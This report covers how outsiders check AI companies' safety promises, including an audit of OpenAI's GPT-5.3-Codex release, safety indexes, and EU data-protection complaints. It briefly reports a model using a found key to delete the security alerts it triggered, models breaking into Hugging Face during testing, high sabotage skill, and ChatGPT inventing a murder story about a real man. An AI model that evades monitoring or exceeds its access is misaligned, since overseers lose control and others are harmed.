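Outsiders can check whether an AI company followed its own safety rules before releasing a chatbot by comparing documents, since testing the chatbot shows only how it behaves. They take a promise from the company's safety framework, look for the event that should have triggered it, and search the system card for evidence that the company did what it had promised. They also compare dated versions of the framework, in case the company changed the promise. The Midas Project does this for the major AI companies and publishes its findings on a dashboard called Watchtower.

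Such an audit works only on promises that state clearly when they apply and what the company must do, and only if there is public evidence of whether the company did it. A ban on releasing any model that lies more than half the time meets all three conditions, while a promise to apply appropriate safeguards meets none of them.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software largely on its own, on 5 February 2026. Within days the Midas Project accused the company of breaking California's SB 53 by not following its own framework. Nolan reported that the case might become the first test of the law.

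The complaint relied on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two danger levels, High and Critical. A table sets out the capability that defines each level, the risk it creates and the safeguards it requires. The dispute is about the cybersecurity row:

| Column | Content for "High" cybersecurity |
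|---|---|
| Capability | The model can automate complete cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful software flaws |
| Risk | Malicious users could launch more attacks. Also, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that could bypass OpenAI's own controls could undermine its ability to manage every other risk |
| Safeguards | Protection against theft of the model, safeguards against misuse before external release, and safeguards against *misalignment* for large-scale internal use |

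A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as those needed for a cyberattack, without human direction.

In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. It had no definite proof that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests. On one of them, it succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks. OpenAI wrote that it was activating the associated safeguards, and described at length those aimed at malicious users.

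To address misalignment when the model is used inside the company, OpenAI described a monitoring system that reviews the model's work only after it is done. It conceded that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document in which its framework requires it to show that its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI itself published both this admission and the rating that triggered the requirement.

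In its defence, OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this.

OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The phrase "in conjunction with" in the table qualifies the risk that misalignment safeguards address. A second table, on capabilities that OpenAI was still studying, also links a misalignment report to long-range autonomy.

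But the phrase appears in the risk column. The safeguards column has its own condition, large-scale internal use, and OpenAI could have added autonomy there if it had wanted a second condition. Ten months before the dispute, Stein-Perlman (2025) noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that cybersecurity was the only category to trigger these safeguards. The framework also lists five claims that OpenAI might make to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm, and the first is that the model lacks autonomous capability. That suggests OpenAI should have made this argument in a Safeguards Report, with evidence, instead of using it as a reason not to write one.

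Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, and reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also found OpenAI's explanation unconvincing. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

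Mowshowitz also argues that even under OpenAI's own reading, the safeguards were required because it could not rule out long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for autonomy and relied on stand-ins such as TerminalBench, a set of computer tasks. Although it had treated uncertainty about cyber capability as a reason for caution, it treated the lack of proof of autonomy as a reason not to act.

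The two definitions make that difference hard to justify. A model can qualify as High in cybersecurity by automating a complete attack, and OpenAI wrote that it could not rule this out. A model that can do this has something very close to long-range autonomy.

The test results in the system card are mixed. OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's CAISI found that the model was still making progress after tens of hours of work. In one exercise, the model found a key in a log file and used it to delete the security alerts it had set off. But it solved none of the multi-stage attacks in a separate test by Irregular, a security company. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found little covert behaviour but greater skill at sabotage than in any model it had tested before. Apollo warned that this could weaken safety arguments based mainly on what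 a model cannot do.

The critics' reading of the text is better, though OpenAI's is not absurd. SB 53's good-faith exemption covers only public statements, so the ambiguity would help OpenAI against the charge of breaking its framework only if a court accepted its reading. A charge of misleading the public would be harder to prove, because OpenAI disclosed the problem in the system card.

The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. No enforcement over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public since, and California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI arose from the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz doubts that a fine would have mattered, writing that he would not delay such a release by even a day to avoid paying millions.

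### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI kept releasing models with the same rating. On 5 March, a month after the complaint, it published the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) for its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability.

OpenAI has since published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for legal purposes. OpenAI describes it as the company's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the one required by the EU's Code of Practice. In its announcement, the company wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law.

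A repeat of the Midas Project's audit against the new document would find no breach. The new document's second cyber tier describes almost the same capability as the old High level, but has no list of required safeguards. OpenAI instead promises "appropriate" mitigations and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. OpenAI also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. The new framework is broader in one respect, since it covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

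The EU Code gave OpenAI a separate reason to write this document, so the complaint may have had little to do with it. Even so, OpenAI would probably no longer breach SB 53's duty to follow a framework if it skipped the misalignment safeguards in the older Preparedness Framework. Outsiders could still argue that a false claim to follow the Preparedness Framework was misleading.

Within months, OpenAI ran into the kind of danger that the disputed clause was meant to address. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on 20 July, reported that limited internal use of a long-running model had revealed failures that pre-release tests had missed, and that the company had paused access. That month, other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing.

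eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the response in August. OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one type and tightened the controls on its research systems. It also expanded its monitoring, so that a process stops unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The company estimated that this takes about 20% more computing power for the work it monitors. It called its framework outdated and said it was preparing a new version.

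Monitoring that can stop a model in the middle of a task is close to what OpenAI lacked in February. But OpenAI made the change after its own incidents, and there is no sign that the complaint played a part. Those incidents involved other models, so they do not show that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it called for the law to go further. An expert told Fortune (2026) that this might help prevent a catastrophe but might also hinder OpenAI's competitors.

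### The findings on Google, xAI and Anthropic

On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new safety evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", but it published none with this update. When the Midas Project asked why, Google replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a second question, Google said that it had also run more safety tests and that they showed the update was safe.

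Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week later with a separate report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model, and that the public had used it for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. The inference is plausible but unproven, because a model can also score higher when it has more time to reason. The fairer comparison would be with the previous version of Deep Think. As Gallagher quotes it, the promise is to evaluate the model, so Google may have kept its word if it did that privately, but outsiders cannot check.

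Judging xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1 requires less inference, because the model scored 71.9% on the MASK dishonesty test and the company's limit was 50%. xAI had published the framework containing that limit six months after its own deadline, following a draft that consisted largely of placeholders. Its later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just under the limit. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone could move such a score by about three points either way, so the result is weak evidence that the model's true rate is below 50%.

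Gallagher's case against Anthropic involves no broken promise. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the central commitment of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which was to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Its separate framework for SB 53, a law it had endorsed, defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. An audit would have to compare old and new versions to detect the retreat, because comparing current promises with current conduct would reveal nothing wrong.

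### The AI Safety Index

Some outsiders grade companies on many practices at once. The best-known example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing.

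The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from system cards, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the grades in each area, then averaged the area scores.

| Company | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score out of 4.3 | Answered the survey |
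|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

One passage in the index gives OpenAI a C+, but its score is just short of the 2.3 needed for that grade.

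The survey produced evidence that could not have been found by comparing published documents. OpenAI disclosed that external testing of its model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". No other company explained how its external tests related to internal use. The institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before it begins, in the same month that OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

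Otherwise, the index has the usual weaknesses of work based on public documents. The institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify what companies report and has to assume it is true. It also struggles to tell a company with poor practices from one that has good practices but publishes little about them.

The panel is not neutral on AI policy. Most of its members are academics, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. But Sneha Revanur founded and leads Encode, whose general counsel had publicly disputed OpenAI's account of GPT-5.3-Codex. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, founded the organisation Evitable and initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk. The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and absence of conflicts of interest. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot recalculate the results with any one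 reviewer left out.

One reviewer probably has a modest effect on a company's score. If all seven reviewers graded every area, one who marked a company a full letter lower throughout would reduce its score by about 0.14. That could change OpenAI's letter grade, but not the order of the top three. The effect would be larger in areas that fewer reviewers graded.

The choice of indicators also reflects the institute's views. One records whether a company endorsed the institute's October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Another records whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute or declining to help it. Reviewers choose their own weights, so nobody outside the panel knows how much these indicators counted.

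### Promises to the White House

A more mechanical method depends less on the scorers' opinions. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as red-teaming, security and watermarking. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments. A company scored a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described.

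Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest. Two people answering at random, with about the same share of yeses, would agree roughly half the time, so the agreement was only moderate, even on yes-or-no questions. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments, such as a general promise to "empower" trust and safety teams.

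OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. The average was 53%, and Apple, which joined last, scored 13%. Companies did worst on protecting *model weights*, the files that someone would need to copy a model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on that commitment, and the average was 17%. (The results section gives 22.9%, but that is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks, because the maximum would then be 20.8%.)

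A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence, so OpenAI's score does not mean that it kept 83% of its promises and broke the rest. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and some companies had good reason to keep security details private. High scores can also mislead: watermarking averaged 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models got the points automatically.

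Readers can check each White House score because the researchers published a reason and a source for it, but the scores measure disclosure more than conduct. The safety index takes account of lawsuits, press investigations and survey answers, but readers have to trust the panel's judgement.

### Did the scores change anything?

Wang and colleagues scored the companies only once, so their results cannot show whether scoring changed anything. The results also don't show whether the commitments had any effect. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later, but the researchers suspect that the first group's practices already suited the commitments better.

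Of the eight companies graded in both editions of the safety index, one improved, four got worse and three kept the same grade. Part of the decline may have come from indicators the institute added on safety incidents and military use, which made the assessment harder. Meta, the one company that improved, had published a more detailed safety framework, but approaching legal deadlines in the US and the EU gave it another reason to do so.

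Companies can also refuse to take part. xAI answered the institute's survey for every earlier edition but not for this one. A low grade does a company little harm if its customers don't care, and answering questions gives critics more material.

AI scores may work better indirectly, by helping campaigners and legislators even if companies ignore the scores. Wang and colleagues cite Kogen's study of an older index that ranks technology and telecoms companies on users' rights. Kogen interviewed companies and campaign groups and found that the index gave social movements clear, newsworthy information they could use.

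### Why companies weaken their promises

If two companies skip the same safeguard but only one had promised it, only that company has broken its framework under SB 53. Mowshowitz makes this point about OpenAI, which faced a possible penalty because it had made a good commitment and then been honest about not meeting it. The easiest way for a company to avoid such a penalty is to promise less, which SB 53 allows.

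Competition also pushes companies to weaken their promises, probably more than the legal risk does. OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025, before California passed the law. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, when it had previously ruled out anything above "medium". OpenAI also allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, it must confirm what the rival did, announce the adjustment, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk and remain more protective than the rival. If every company adopted such a clause, one careless competitor could still lead the others to weaken their safeguards to just above its own.

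The same rewrite added the misalignment safeguards that OpenAI later disputed, and Stein-Perlman thought it addressed the risks of internal use much better than the old version did. A change is not in itself evidence of bad faith, because a company that could never revise its framework would be stuck with outdated tests.

Anthropic's explanation for dropping its pause commitment is the most informative, because it describes how a strict promise can distort judgement. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it put the company under heavy pressure to conclude that its models did not have the dangerous capabilities in question. Finding that a model had crossed a threshold might have forced the company to slow down while its competitors carried on. He does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told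 TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

If Karnofsky is right, a weaker promise with honest measurement could be safer than a strict one that tempts a company to misjudge its own models. OpenAI faced a similar temptation with GPT-5.3-Codex. It interpreted its safeguards as depending on whether the model had long-range autonomy, then decided whether it did without a robust test. But dropping the promise relieves the pressure to misjudge by removing the consequence of finding a danger, and that consequence was the reason to measure the danger.

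The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases citing what competitors might do. Gallagher notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted this in July 2024, arguing that investors would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns.

The timing is only limited evidence that companies rewrite promises because outsiders check them. Anthropic wrote its thinner framework just before SB 53 took effect, which suggests the law was the reason, and its explanation for dropping the pause suggests the reason was competition. OpenAI announced its narrower reading of the misalignment clause in the system card, before the Midas Project complained. Of these changes, only OpenAI's second framework came after a complaint, and European rules could also explain it.

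The prediction that scrutiny makes safety claims vaguer therefore looks partly right. The frameworks have grown longer and cover more risks. Google DeepMind, for example, added manipulation, misalignment and internal use to its framework. But the index's reviewers found few numerical thresholds and little clarity about what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards, which leaves outsiders less to test.

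Independent audits would not solve this on their own. Gallagher expects that an auditor would find Anthropic in compliance with its legal framework, because the framework requires so little. To keep companies from writing the rules for their own audits, Gallagher suggests copying US financial reporting, where a non-profit board overseen by the SEC writes the accounting standards. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued against detailed rules of this kind, saying that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to know the right standards. Gallagher accepts that legislators should not write the technical details, but wants an expert body to write them instead of the companies.

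## Complaints under data protection law

Anyone in the EU can demand an investigation if an AI company misuses their personal data, although nobody outside government can force one when a company breaches its safety framework. This right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of information about identifiable living people since May 2018. AI companies use such information when they train models on social media posts, store users' conversations or offer a chatbot that makes statements about named people.

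### Who may complain, and to whom

Article 77 of the GDPR lets people complain for free to a *data protection authority*, the national regulator that enforces the law, if they think someone has used their data unlawfully. Under Article 78, complainants can go to court if the authority rejects the complaint or tells them nothing about its progress for three months. They cannot insist on a penalty, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2024 that an authority need not impose a fine or other measure for every breach it finds.

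Article 80(1) lets a non-profit group complain on a person's behalf. The best-known is noyb, which the lawyer Max Schrems founded in Vienna. For example, noyb (2025) complained to Norway's authority about ChatGPT on behalf of one named man. Article 80(2) allows countries to let groups act without anyone's mandate, but only some do.

Elsewhere, a group must find someone whose data the company used. The European Parliament and Council's *Additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025), a new regulation on GDPR procedure, confirms that reporting an infringement does not count as a complaint unless the infringement involves one's own data. A group can easily find a complainant if a company has trained a model on millions of people's Facebook posts, but it cannot find one if the company has skipped a weapons test, because that misuses nobody's data.

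If a company handles the data of people in several countries, the data protection authority in the country of its main European establishment leads the case. Google, Meta, X and OpenAI all have their main European establishment in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads on complaints about them from anywhere in the EU. It investigates, then sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the authorities sit, settles any objections they cannot resolve with the DPC. A company with no European establishment has no lead authority, so each national authority can act alone.

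An authority can demand documents, order a company to correct or delete data, or ban it from using the data. It can also impose a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

The GDPR itself sets no general deadline for the lead authority to finish an investigation. The new regulation does, and the law firm Arthur Cox (2025) notes that it will apply from 2 April 2027. It sets these limits for cross-border complaints:

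- The authority that receives the complaint has two weeks to reject it for missing information, or six weeks to send it to the presumed lead authority.
- The presumed lead authority has six weeks to accept the case or refer a dispute over who should lead to the EDPB.
- The lead authority then has 15 months to produce a draft decision, or 12 months in a simple case. It can extend the 15 months once, by up to a year, if the case is exceptionally complex.

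A complex complaint could therefore take about two and a half years to reach a draft decision without anyone missing a deadline. A late decision remains valid. But a complainant who sues an authority for inaction can point to the missed deadline, and another national authority can in some cases impose temporary measures in its own country.

Complainants also gain the right to see and comment on the preliminary findings, and to respond before the authority rejects their complaint. The authority can close some complaints early if the company has fixed the problem and the complainant does not object within four weeks. In *A missed opportunity for enforcement* (2025), the digital rights network EDRi acknowledges some improvements but warns that the regulation may entrench old problems. The regulation will not help anyone who has already complained about an AI company, because its deadlines cover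 only complaints filed after it starts to apply.

### False statements by ChatGPT

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. On 29 April 2024, noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT had given a wrong date of birth. OpenAI had said it could not correct the date, only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. Changing one fact reliably is hard because a language model generates answers from billions of numerical settings, not from a file on each person that staff can edit.

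noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, shows how slowly the complaint moved. The Austrian authority attempted conciliation within a month and said it would otherwise send the case to Ireland. noyb asked it not to. In September 2024 the authority decided that the case was not Austria's alone, and in January 2025, almost nine months after noyb filed the complaint, Ireland's DPC passed it to a complaint-handling unit. It was still pending in late 2025.

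The second complaint concerned a much more damaging error. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence (Fortune, 2025). None of this had happened, but other details in the answer resembled his real life. In March 2025 noyb asked Norway's authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust its model. The DPC had taken over the complaint by June, and noyb still lists it as pending 20 months after filing.

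ChatGPT no longer produces the story about Holmen. According to heise online, noyb attributes this to the chatbot's ability to search the web. OpenAI could have added search even if no one had complained. Search also does little for people who are barely mentioned online, and it does not remove whatever caused the model to produce the story.

The legal dispute is partly about how much accuracy the GDPR requires. A company must take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data. OpenAI could argue that web search, blocked prompts and a warning about mistakes are reasonable steps for a technology that always makes some errors. noyb argues, in a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that a company cannot spread false information and then add a small disclaimer saying it may not be true.

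An invented statement may not count as personal data. According to Jansen in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, that depends on whether it appears fictional or factual. On that test, Holmen's complaint looks strong, because ChatGPT presented the murders as fact in answer to a factual question. A DPC ruling could settle the matter for everyone a chatbot defames, whereas a fix for one name helps only that person.

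### Training on Meta and X users' posts

A company needs a legal basis for using personal data. It can ask for consent or claim a *legitimate interest*, which means that it needs the data for a lawful purpose that people's rights do not outweigh. Meta relied on legitimate interest when it announced that from late June 2024 it would train AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts by European adults.

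On 6 June noyb complained in 11 countries, arguing that Meta needed consent. Eight days later, Meta paused the plan at the DPC's request. The complaints probably added pressure to talks that were already under way. Their timing suggests that they worked, but Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the pause to "intensive engagement" between the DPC and Meta.

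The pause lasted nearly a year. The EDPB issued an opinion in December 2024 at the DPC's request. It accepted that legitimate interest can justify AI training under certain conditions. Meta improved its notices, made it easier for users to object, and added measures to remove identifying details and filter the model's outputs. It then began training in late May 2025. noyb had won a delay and better safeguards, but users still had to opt out instead of being asked for consent.

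In X's case, the regulator acted before the campaigners did. In early August 2024 the DPC asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the first time a lead authority had used such powers over AI. X agreed within days to suspend this use, but noyb still filed nine complaints on 12 August because it thought the DPC had avoided the main question of whether X needed consent.

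In September X made the suspension permanent, but only for posts it had collected between May and the start of August. In April 2025 the DPC began a broader inquiry into X's use of European data to train AI models, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). This inquiry is separate from the DPC's later one into Grok's sexualised images.

Two consumer groups took Meta to court in Germany, where the law lets such groups sue without a mandate from any user. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent order to stop the training. The court refused on 23 May 2025, days before Meta was due to start. It provisionally accepted Meta's claim of legitimate interest, partly because Meta would use only public posts and let users object. It also noted that the DPC had announced no action against the plan.

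Safeguards that Meta had added under pressure in 2024 therefore helped it win in 2025. The Dutch foundation SOMI made a similar application in Schleswig-Holstein, but the court there refused it in August because SOMI had waited too long for the matter to count as urgent. Neither court gave a final ruling on whether the training was lawful. The groups had sued where no official had found a violation, which regular plaintiffs in US water-pollution cases try to avoid doing.

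### Italy's action against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's authority, the Garante, acted much faster against ChatGPT in 2023, and without a complaint. On 20 March, a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante opened a case after press reports about the fault, according to its eventual decision, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (Garante Privacy, 2024). Ten days after the fault, it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country.

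On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met a list of conditions. Within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, offered an opt-out from training and introduced an age check. The Cross-Border Data Forum argues that the company made these changes because a regulator forced it to. The evidence for this is unusually good, since the Garante set the conditions first and ChatGPT returned to Italy after OpenAI had met them.

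In November 2024 the Garante decided to fine OpenAI €15 million, though the fine did not last. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports that the Garante found OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not properly informed people. The Garante also found that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 breach and lacked age checks at launch. It ordered the company to run a six-month public awareness campaign in the Italian media.

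OpenAI appealed, and the court in Rome (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 without examining whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. PPC Land (2026) explains that the outcome depended on the creation of an Irish subsidiary. OpenAI had no European establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so Italy was entitled to act. It set up its Irish company on 24 March 2023, four days after the fault. The DPC recognised that company as OpenAI's European establishment in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open.

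The court held that unfinished proceedings must move to the new lead authority. The Garante had argued that it could still punish infringements that ended before the change. The judge rejected this because a court would then have to examine the merits of a case to find out who could decide it. The rule sensibly avoids disputes over jurisdiction, but it also lets a company change regulators during an investigation by opening an office. The court made no finding about OpenAI's motives.

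By March 2026, no other data protection authority had published a final decision on the period of ChatGPT's launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. Poland's authority had opened a case after the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained about false biographical details, and France's had received at least five complaints. PPC Land reports that the court noted other authorities had transferred their files to Ireland after February 2024.

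DeepSeek also had no European establishment when its chatbot became popular in January 2025. Euroconsumers, a coalition of consumer groups, complained to the Garante about how the company handled personal data. On 28 January the Garante asked DeepSeek what data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data.

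The immediate reason for the Garante's order was DeepSeek's reply. The complaint may have brought the company to the Garante's attention, but its app was already on front pages around the world. The block was still in place in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

| Case | Trigger | Time to first action | Result | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Authority's own initiative after press reports | 10 days | €15 million fine, later annulled | Privacy notice, training opt-out and age check |
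| ChatGPT, Austria, 2024 | noyb complaint | Under 1 month, to attempted conciliation | With the DPC, pending in late 2025 | No correction on record |
| Meta's AI training, 2024 | DPC talks and noyb complaints | 8 days after the complaints | Pause of nearly a year | Better notices, easier objection, technical safeguards |
| X's AI training, 2024 | DPC court application | Before noyb complained | Permanent suspension for some posts, then an inquiry | X stopped using those posts |
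| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | Consumer complaint and publicity | Within days | Block on processing Italians' data | Service withdrawn from Italian app stores |
| ChatGPT, Norway, 2025 | noyb complaint | No enforcement step on record | With the DPC, pending | False story gone, probably through web search |
| Meta's AI training, Germany, 2025 | Consumer groups' court applications | Rulings within weeks | Both refused | None |

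In each of the fast cases, an authority was free to act and used or threatened an order to stop processing data. Under such an order the company loses users or data at once, whereas a fine takes years and may be overturned on appeal.

### How often complaints succeed

From 2018 to 2023, only 1.3% of GDPR cases in Europe ended in a fine. PPC Land attributes the figure to EDPB data, and noyb, which wants tougher enforcement, has publicised it. Enforcement fails less often than the figure suggests, because many cases are minor or end when a company answers a request. But Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and imposed just two fines, totalling €47,000, so even serious breaches there may rarely lead to a fine.

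Figures from the campaign group noyb also point to delay. In October 2026 it counted 890 of its own cases, 408 of them pending. It filed only 21 complaints in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025 out now!*, so most of the pending cases must be older than that.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) concluded 208 cross-border complaints in 2025, up from 145. It also reported 163 amicable settlements through the cross-border procedure, which suggests that most complaints end in an agreement rather than a ruling. An agreement can give the complainant a quick remedy, but it sets no precedent for later complainants. The DPC imposed €530.8 million in fines that year, all but €773,000 from one case against TikTok.

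Many large fines also remain unpaid. PPC Land cites noyb's claim that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had imposed on major companies. This is at least partly because companies appeal and Irish courts must confirm a fine before the state can collect it.

The authorities blame much of the delay on their workload. The DPC received 16,160 new cases in 2025, up 45%, and concluded 11,734, so its backlog grew by about 4,400. Its definition of a case includes some requests for advice. Its budget rose by only about €1 million, to €29.1 million, and it had 295 staff at the end of the year. Many people used AI to write longer and more complex complaints, which added to the workload. *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (Brennan, 2026) reports that the commissioners have asked for "something short and to the point".

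Portugal's authority points to its procedure, which requires paper originals and specialist legal staff, of whom it has too few. It proposed a reform in September 2025. Critics think a lack of resources explains less in Ireland. More staff would not have fixed the DPC's refusal to investigate part of a complaint about Meta, filed the day the GDPR took effect. PPC Land notes that the EU's General Court ruled against the DPC over that refusal in January 2025.

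Persistent complainants sometimes win, but it can take years. In September 2026 the DPC fined Google €403 million over its use of location data and gave it six months to comply, after complaints from consumer groups (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ireland’s data watchdog has fined Google €403M over location data*). The groups had complained in November 2018. In October 2026 Norway fined Xandr, an advertising company that Microsoft owns, €8.5 million over a complaint that noyb made in 2020. AI models change far faster than these cases moved. OpenAI has replaced the models behind ChatGPT several times since Holmen complained.

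A count of fines also leaves out the work the Data Protection Commission (DPC) does before products launch. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes voluntary talks in which officials try to influence a product's design before a company uses anyone's data. Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that the talks covered about 180 AI products and services from 2021 to 2025. The talks may prevent more harm than complaints do, but campaigners take no part in them and can rarely tell whether an earlier complaint influenced the outcome.

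### What data protection law can reach

The GDPR can apply to AI companies that produce false statements about a person, take data without a legal basis, have weak security or collect children's data without proper safeguards. It also protects the people who help to train models. In October 2026 noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, whose Outlier platform pays freelancers to do this work (noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*). The complaints allege third-party tracking, repeated identity checks and unanswered requests for data. Scale AI says that it discloses its practices and obtains contributors' consent, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform*.

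Data protection law mostly does not cover dangerous capabilities. Suppose one company trains a model on lawfully obtained data, and the model can give expert help with a biological weapon. Another company trains a harmless translation model on private messages it had no right to use. Only the second has an obvious problem under the GDPR. The law does not require a company to test for weapons knowledge, and a data protection authority has no particular expertise in judging such a test.

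Data protection law also doesn't cover loss of control over AI, except where personal data are involved. If an AI agent escaped its restrictions and copied customer records, the company responsible for the records would have to report the breach to the data protection authority, normally within 72 hours. The authority could examine how the records leaked, but it would have no general power to decide whether the agent was safe to run.

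A data protection order does little about a model's other risks, as the DeepSeek case shows. DeepSeek's R1 model did badly in Cisco's safety test, but Italy's Garante acted over personal data. Its order restricted DeepSeek's own service, and Italians could still download the open-weight model and run it themselves.

### Data protection as a substitute for AI law

Some critics say that European authorities have used data protection law as a substitute for AI law. Italy's action in 2023 gives this criticism some support. The Garante forced a chatbot off the market before the AI Act had passed, and some of the regulator's demands, such as a media campaign about AI training, resembled general AI policy. noyb's request for an order to adjust ChatGPT's model also comes close to product regulation.

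But the Garante was enforcing an existing law against a new product. The GDPR applies to every technology that uses personal data, and its duties to have a legal basis and inform people were almost five years old when the Garante acted. The AI Act leaves those duties in place. The Cross-Border Data Forum's article questions whether the €15 million fine was proportionate, but still says it is hard to dispute that OpenAI neglected basic requirements at launch.

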